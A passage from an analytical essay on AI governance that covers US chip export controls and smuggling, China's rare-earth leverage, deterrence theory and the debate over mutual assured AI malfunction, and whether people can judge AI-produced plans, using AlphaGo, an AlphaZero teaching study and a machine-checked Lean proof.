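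They were arguing against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected these imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps in the network. The history of AI chips since 2022 partly supports both sides, because the United States has kept a very large advantage while giving China strong reasons to reduce it.

### How an AI chip is made

An advanced AI chip passes through several companies that nobody can quickly replace. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips but does not manufacture them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put Nvidia's share of China's AI computing market at 90 per cent before the US export controls.

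TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips by printing billions of tiny switches, called transistors, on silicon. More transistors in the same area usually let a chip do more calculations. According to Epoch AI, the TSMC process for Nvidia's latest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million.

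SMIC is behind largely because it cannot buy the best lithography machines, which use light to project a chip's pattern onto silicon. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength makes it possible to print finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and it has never shipped one to China. SMIC uses an older type of machine and has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

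The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips so that data can move in and out quickly. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, but AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argued that significant gaps in US policy were still helping China catch up.

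Several governments therefore have authority over part of the chain. The United States has unusually broad authority because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so it can forbid a factory in Taiwan from making a chip for a customer in China.

### What the United States forbids

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or the equipment to make such chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about AI, and that chips matter because advanced systems need so much computing power. The rules have changed repeatedly since then, often in response to how companies and governments reacted to the previous version.

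| Date | US action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designs slower chips that meet the limits |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits to cover more chips | Nvidia designs the still slower H20, and smuggling grows |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smugglers sell banned chips worth over $1 billion in about three months |
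| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | China restricts H20 imports |
| January 2026 | Considers H200 sales case by case | China holds back large-scale imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | China threatens countermeasures |

McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 is the most powerful AI chip the United States has approved for China. It calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and in late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved customers. Under the rule that followed in January, Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China, and the US government collected a 25 per cent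 tariff when they entered the United States.

By May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the companies held off buying after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. Their combined computing power was about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce in all of 2026.

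The US government has never approved Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A Chinese company could still rent them in another country, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS (2026) announced in mid-November that it was closing this route.

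The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The units measure "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the cluster size at which MIRI's proposed treaty would begin monitoring.

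This rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects. A supplier has to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre's operator will not provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies operating there can send monthly reports instead. By threatening to withhold chips, the United States can learn where they are and who is using them.

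It is less certain that US law allows this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. A country may hold a chokepoint for years before its own laws allow it to use that power fully.

### How many chips get through

Researchers have to estimate how many chips are smuggled because there are no public records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two estimates. The first began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The largest case involved employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accused of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations,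 shipments that never reached China and undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that investigators had found a quarter of the total.

Reporters had found dozens of dealers selling banned chips in China, so for its second estimate Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. This method gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the first. The combined estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range ran from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

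Trade records are a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is similar, but its model of the dealers borrows from CNAS's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

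Even with smuggling on this scale, the controls have left China with much less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. The controls did not cause the whole difference, since American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres and Beijing has refused chips it could have had.

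### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million for 2026. The average Nvidia chip also does six to seven times as much work. Counted in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which put Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of US output.

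Many of Huawei's chips have contained foreign parts. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. If it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China is making progress on memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's main limit would then be the performance of each chip, which depends on lithography. Epoch AI thinks China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to be ready until after 2030. Without them, SMIC could not match TSMC's transistor density this decade, though Huawei plans to compensate by packing more silicon into each chip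 and eventually stacking processors vertically.

When a country is short of chips, its AI models can lag by less than its chips do. Huawei's best chip in 2026 does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so it is about four years behind. Yet through 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by months. Chinese developers could use smuggled chips, rent others abroad, and adopt methods that do more with less computing power. They also needed only enough chips for a few large training runs, which take far fewer than serving AI to hundreds of millions of people.

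### What officials expected

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser when the controls began, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. By that standard, the controls have done well so far. Supporters of the controls also foresaw evasion. In a late 2023 analysis, CNAS found relatively little smuggling but expected much more, which then occurred.

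Forecasts of China's own production were less accurate. US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000. Epoch AI now puts the total at 800,000. The counts may not all cover the same models, and the stockpile of foreign parts explains much of the gap. Still, an official who relied on the lowest figure would have badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could supply.

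The United States allowed H200 sales to China because officials had come to fear that a complete ban was encouraging China to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. They thought that selling an older model could slow that effort without giving up the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, said in January 2026 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". McGuire argued that the United States should keep the controls because Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia anyway.

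Beijing made the officials' plan hard to carry out by restricting H200 imports. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, it did so to reduce China's dependence on US technology, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. The American conditions may have made the restrictions more likely, because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and Chinese officials reportedly worried that somebody there might add hidden vulnerabilities.

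China's decision makes sense for the same reason as in the earlier example of the manufacturer. A supplier that has cut off a buyer once may do it again, so the buyer still has reason to develop a substitute even if the supplier offers to resume sales. Refusing the offer may even help, since Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market is projected to fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026.

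### China's rare earths

China had its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which manufacturers need for the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. They are not especially rare in the ground, but they are hard to separate from ore and from one another. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), while Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts its share of refining capacity at about 70 per cent. Either share would give it great power over buyers.

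In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring exporters to get a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does over foreign chips made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States did not impose the additional 100 per cent tariff it had threatened on Chinese goods.

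China kept the April licences in force. On 9 November 2026, the day before the October controls were due to return, it extended their suspension until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). It later extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). These short extensions let China keep threatening to cut off supplies while it negotiates.

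Carrying out the threat would hurt China too. When the United States restricted remote access to chips in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought Beijing should negotiate and hold off on new rare-earth controls, because they would destroy the trade truce. Each government can now seriously harm the other's industries, so an official planning a new restriction has to consider how the other government might retaliate.

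American buyers of rare earths have the same reason to look for substitutes as Chinese buyers of chips. In July 2025, three months after China introduced the licences, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for some of its products. New refineries will take years to build, but each new Chinese restriction strengthens the case for paying for them.

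### What the chip controls say about powerful plans

When the US announced its chip export controls in October 2022, anyone who knew that China depended on foreign chips could understand how they were supposed to work, without a scientific discovery or help from an advanced AI. Within a few years, the controls had changed what one of the world's largest economies could buy, build and develop. They are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that any act with very large effects must be too complex for people to understand.

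The general kinds of response were much easier to predict than the details. Farrell and Newman had drawn attention in 2019 to the potential overuse of these tools and to how targeted states might respond. A careful reviewer could have expected smuggling, stockpiling, retaliation and investment in substitutes, but would have had little basis for predicting that 660,000 H100-equivalents would be smuggled or that China would leave 600,000 approved chips in a warehouse. As with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the surprises came from other people's choices, and US officials could change the rules after seeing those choices.

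The controls are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's narrower claim about plans that could save the world, because they have not stopped anyone from building advanced AI. A government that wants a lead over a rival can be satisfied if the rival has 4 per cent as much new computing power. But a halt depends on the absolute amount of computing power, as Scher and colleagues point out. A single working cluster of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 could exceed the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 20 minutes.

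The controls also leave American developers free to continue, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. To use chips to end the acute risk period, the governments with authority over the supply chain would have to restrict their own companies as well as China's. They would also need to agree, since one country that kept its part of the chain open could help others get around the restrictions. If they did, the basic order would be as easy to understand as the chip rules in MIRI's treaty.

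Nobody knows how long such an order would work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose building the means to halt dangerous AI development, with control of specialised chips as one of the main tools. One question they want researchers to answer is how long a country would take to produce AI chips domestically. Since 2022, China has been developing its own chips in response to controls meant to preserve an American lead, which has probably shortened that time and made a halt harder to maintain.

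## How deterrent threats work, and what a threat against AI projects would need

Chip controls weaken as the countries they target learn to make their own chips. A deterrent threat does not weaken in this way, because it works through what another government expects. One government declares that it will punish another for taking a forbidden step. If the threat succeeds, the second government does not take the step, and the first does not have to punish it.

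In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted such threats with brute force. An army that seizes a town succeeds by fighting, whereas the power to hurt works best when it is held in reserve. He noted that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the threat of violence was enough to make the Danes submit.

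A threat, unlike brute force, depends on the target's choice, so the target has to know which actions will bring the harm and which will avoid it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalled that British and American diplomats warned Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in the early 1950s that his obstinacy could ruin his country. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling concluded that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself.

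The power of a deterrent therefore depends on the target understanding it. The target does not have to understand everything, since a government can deter an enemy with weapons it keeps secret. But if the target could not understand the terms of a threat, the threat would have no effect until somebody carried it out.

### When a threat deters, and when it is believable

Suppose a state expects to gain 10 by crossing a line and to lose 50 if its rival catches and punishes it. The threat deters the state only if the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent (10 ÷ 50). The same reasoning applies to secret cheating on a treaty.

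This assumes that a state that stays behind the line is safe. Schelling insisted that a threat include this assurance, because a person who expects to suffer whatever he does has no reason to obey. Suppose the rival punishes 40 per cent of the states that cross the line but also, by mistake, 25 per cent of those that do not. Crossing is now worth 10 − 20 = −10, and obeying is worth −12.5. The state does better to cross, even though its 40 per cent chance of punishment is twice the 20 per cent that would have deterred it before. The state is deterred only if crossing raises its chance of punishment by more than 20 percentage points.

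The target also has to believe the threat, and it has reason to only if punishing would harm the threatener less than letting the step succeed. Suppose the step would do the threatener 40 units of harm. If punishing would do it 15 units of harm, the target can expect the threatener to act, but if punishing would do it 60, the target may reasonably expect it to back down.

A threatener that cannot reduce what it would lose by punishing can increase what it would lose by backing down. Schelling described how Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island near the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so an attacker had to expect them to fight and the United States to help them. In the example, if backing down also lost the threatener 30 in its allies' trust, it would lose 70 by doing nothing and 60 by punishing, so it would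 do better to punish.

Governments sometimes try to seem as if they would have no choice but to carry out a threat. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". A truly automatic response would be easy to believe, but nobody could stop it if a false warning triggered it.

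### The false alarm of June 1980

Nuclear deterrence takes one sentence to explain: if you attack us, we will destroy you. Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching from Soviet submarines, and then more. Officers sent bomber crews to their aircraft, and the crews started the engines. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off. But the number of missiles on the screens kept changing, command posts had different figures, and the radars and satellites showed no attack, so the officers called off the alert.

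Engineers traced the error to a computer chip that cost 46 cents. The warning centre tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The chip caused another false alarm three days later.

Nobody involved misunderstood the threat, but carrying it out depended on American sensors, computers and officers, and the officers had only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. The alarm did no lasting harm because people could check what the screens showed against other evidence before they acted.

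### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to AI in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would use covert interference or, if necessary, open attack to disable a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every great power expected this, none could safely try to dominate the others. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

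They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing ten years of research in one year. At that speed, a country six months ahead would have a lead worth five years of ordinary progress.

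*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM partly as a prediction and partly as a policy. The prediction is that states will threaten one another's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. The policy is meant to make those threats less dangerous:

- Governments would tell one another how their responses would escalate, from mild interference to severe attacks, and would discuss which projects they could not tolerate.
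- They would build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would let rivals see what the data centres were doing, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance.
- In time, inspections would supplement spying.

The policy thus asks each country to leave its own most valuable projects open to attack.

Nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack that provoked it, but disabling an AI project under MAIM prevents the outcome the threatener fears. This makes a MAIM threat easier to believe. It also makes the threat weaker, because a state that ignores it may lose only the project, which it would have had to give up to comply. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this objection soon after the paper appeared.

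Suppose again that success is worth 10 to a state and that trying costs it 1, but that sabotage only removes the gain and adds no punishment. The state will try unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when it expected to lose 50. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project. If protection raised the cost of trying from 1 to 4, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. But good protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

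### A line that a project can cross gradually

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody has said clearly what would provoke an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion can serve as a line, at least once a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation without people. Governments could agree on earlier lines as monitoring improved. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive the attack would have to be. No rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. If talks failed to make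 a line clear, mild sabotage could serve as a warning.

The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, and everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas automation of research can increase gradually. Suppose AI systems did their share of a project almost instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed. With 80 per cent of the work automated, the project would run five times as fast, and with 95 per cent automated, twenty times. A country could therefore get most of the speed that frightened its rivals and still claim that its project was not fully autonomous.

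A government could avoid this by choosing a cruder line, such as the limits on training computation in MIRI's proposed treaty. That would forbid many harmless projects and might miss a dangerous one that needed little computing power. The American and Chinese governments began talks on AI in 2026 but have not announced either kind of line.

### Seeing the danger in time

A government also has to know when somebody has crossed the line. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that any such threat assumes there is a level of AI progress that other countries can detect and interrupt before it is too late. He thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

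Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but may not reveal how far a project has got. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories. Spies could observe more, but what they learned would help their own country in the AI race, and a crisis could start if they were caught.

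If analysts miss a dangerous project, its owner may become too strong to resist, but if they mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, their government may attack a country that has obeyed the rules. False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a country watches 200 large foreign projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Its analysts have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they would raise about ten false alarms and at most one correct warning. A government that attacked on every alarm could not assure other countries that they would be safe if they obeyed the rules, and Schelling thought a threat needs that assurance.

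The officers in 1980 could check one set of instruments against another within minutes, because radar can detect missiles. An analyst who suspects that a foreign data centre is running an intelligence recursion has no equally direct test. Arnold also fears that each side would expect the other to attack on weak evidence, and so would want to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposal to let rivals see more, but a weaker defence of the threat itself, because the threat gives each country a reason to hide the projects it most wants to protect.

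### Whether an attack would work, or start a war

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would stop a determined country for long, because the country could rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which governments could not quickly hide or protect without falling behind. That describes projects in 2025 well, but it would stop being true if better algorithms let developers do the same work on much less hardware.

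*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to covert interference, rivals would have to threaten missile strikes instead. The paper calls this situation dangerously unstable.

The victim might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, they would ignore China's threat.

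Whether a threat is believable depends heavily on whether the attack would work. Suppose a rival's success would do the threatener 40 units of harm, and an attack would carry a 10 per cent chance of a war that does 300. The expected harm from attacking is 30, so the attack is worthwhile if it is certain to stop the project. If it has only an even chance of stopping the project, it prevents just 20 units of expected harm, and the rival has good reason to think the threat is a bluff.

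Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country would begin with mild measures, to show it was serious without starting a war, and that attitudes would change once governments understood the stakes. Few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. But governments learned what nuclear weapons could do from the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They have seen no comparable demonstration of an AI giving one country lasting dominance, and if one occurred, it might be too late to deter anybody.

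In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later reviewed the debate and estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. This result is sensitive to his guesses, since three chances of 80 per cent would give 51 per cent and three of 50 per cent would give 12.5 per cent. He left open whether the arrangement would then last for years.

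### Models and war games

No government has tested MAIM openly, so researchers have had to study it with mathematical models and games. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the fixed cost of going first. Striking first pays only if the value of winning exceeds

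(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*.

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a strike with an even chance of success makes sense only if the value of winning exceeds 1,020. If the chance falls to one in ten, that value must exceed 9,100. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make waiting safe. The paper argues that nothing comparable protects the loser of a race to AGI. A country that waited would either face complete domination by its rival or, if the rival had failed to align its AI, share in the disaster. This is a strong objection to relying on retaliation, and it explains why Hendrycks and his colleagues rely instead on stopping a project before it succeeds.

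RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a series of choices by the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding new "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Mutual sabotage in this model is a failure of deterrence, because the two countries carry out the attacks that a successful threat would have made unnecessary.

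*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It calculates how severe the dangers must be before pausing serves a state's own interests. The size of the lead matters, because the state that is ahead can pause while it still has the advantage, while the one behind is tempted to take less care. A believable threat of sabotage would give a state another reason to pause, though a state that already feared losing control of its AI might pause without one.

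Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) described a simulation in which teams represent countries and AI companies. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. This supports the prediction that rivals would act, but only modestly, because the players risked no real war. The result is less encouraging for the policy of threatening AI projects, because a threat that players carry out has failed to deter.

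Two of the original RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that American technological progress can continue. Countries would have less reason to attack AI projects that could survive an attack. But a dangerous project could survive too, so resilience might prevent a war over AI without ending the acute risk period.

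### Why MIRI's researchers reject a world of threats

In their research agenda for MIRI, Barnett and Scher call a world that relies on such deterrence "Threat of Sabotage". They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They conclude that it carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, as does every other course they consider except an international halt.

One of their reasons is timing. Countries must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its *breakout time*, the time its owner would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If spies need three months to notice a project, leaders need one month to decide and their forces need another month to act, the response takes five months, so a breakout time of four months is too short. Security also has to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing an AI, yet weak enough for rival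 governments to see and disrupt the project. Victims may also learn from each act of sabotage how to prevent the next one.

Even a stable balance between governments would leave the alignment problem unsolved. The United States and China might convince each other that neither sought dominance but still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Schelling remarked that the threat of damage does not work against an unmanned vehicle. Similarly, a government might stop a project when threatened, but the threat would come too late if the developers had already lost control of their AI.

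Barnett and Scher think governments could make such a world more stable by allowing more monitoring and dismantling some of their data centres and chip factories. If a project's speed depended entirely on its computing power, halving the available chips would double its breakout time. With enough of these changes, they say, the arrangement would resemble the international controls they prefer, with the threat of force enforcing the rules. But a country that had AI systems that could do AI research could break out quickly even with few chips. Governments might therefore have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher think would be hard to verify.

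## Why a short plan can be hard to understand and a long one easy to check

The length of a plan is a poor guide to whether people can judge it. A few sentences can explain how a treaty, an export control or a threat works, but that doesn't make the shortest plan that would end the acute risk period the one to trust. AI systems that play board games, prove theorems and argue about politics provide some evidence on this, because they have already produced things that people could not have.

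### A move that experts could not explain

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to a white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Most professionals would not have considered the move. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, called it "creative" and "unique". Lee took unusually long to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

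The move was easy to describe, since nine yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of the board's 361 points. It was hard to judge because the reasons for it depended on how the rest of the game might go. Halfway through the game, the commentators could see the whole board but could not tell who was ahead, although AlphaGo's estimate already pointed to a win.

AlphaGo's play became less puzzling once people knew that it was maximising its chance of winning, not its margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. This explained why some of its moves looked slack, but not why a particular move improved its odds.

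A plan to end AI risk could be short and still puzzling. Suppose an AI advised governments to open their first inspection office in Oslo. Any official could understand the instruction, but the reasons for it might take a year to explain.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Experts who cannot explain a move may still be able to learn the idea behind it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *PNAS* published a version of the study in 2025.

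AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched those numbers for patterns linked to the plans AlphaZero chose. They kept a pattern only if it carried information missing from human games and could be learned from examples by a second AI that didn't already know it. They then made puzzles from chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

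Four grandmasters took part, including three rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. Each first attempted a set of puzzles without help. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and gave them new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages below come from the study, and the counts are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

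| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching to 24 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere to tempt Black into chasing it with a pawn, then moved it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that in one line of play White could safely give up the queen. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" once he saw the calculations. He had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the teaching, and he solved two of four new ones afterwards.

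The teaching failed to convey another idea, which was to gain space on the board while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in such a puzzle before the teaching, then rejected the right move in a new puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had only four players and no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching, so part of the gain could have come from easier puzzles in the second set. Still, some of the world's best players apparently learned something new from about a dozen worked examples, with no explanation in words. Some of what an AI knows may therefore be an unfamiliar use of things experts already understand, unlike Yudkowsky's air conditioner, which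 relied on laws its medieval reader had never heard of. But even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of the new puzzles, and a government would be unwise to carry out a plan it understood that poorly.

### Proofs that nobody has read

A mathematical proof can be far too long for anyone to read and still be easy to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The proof came as 17.4 million lines of computer code, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line a second without stopping would take 201 days. Yet a non-profit organisation ran the code through a checking program and declared "full confidence"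 in the proof the day after the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The code was in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. An author writes down the theorem and every step towards it. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms and from what the author has already proved. If it finds a gap, it rejects the proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People who accept the result have to trust the kernel, but they do not have to trust Claude or understand how it found the proof. Nobody can follow the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof, but people have good reason to believe its conclusion.

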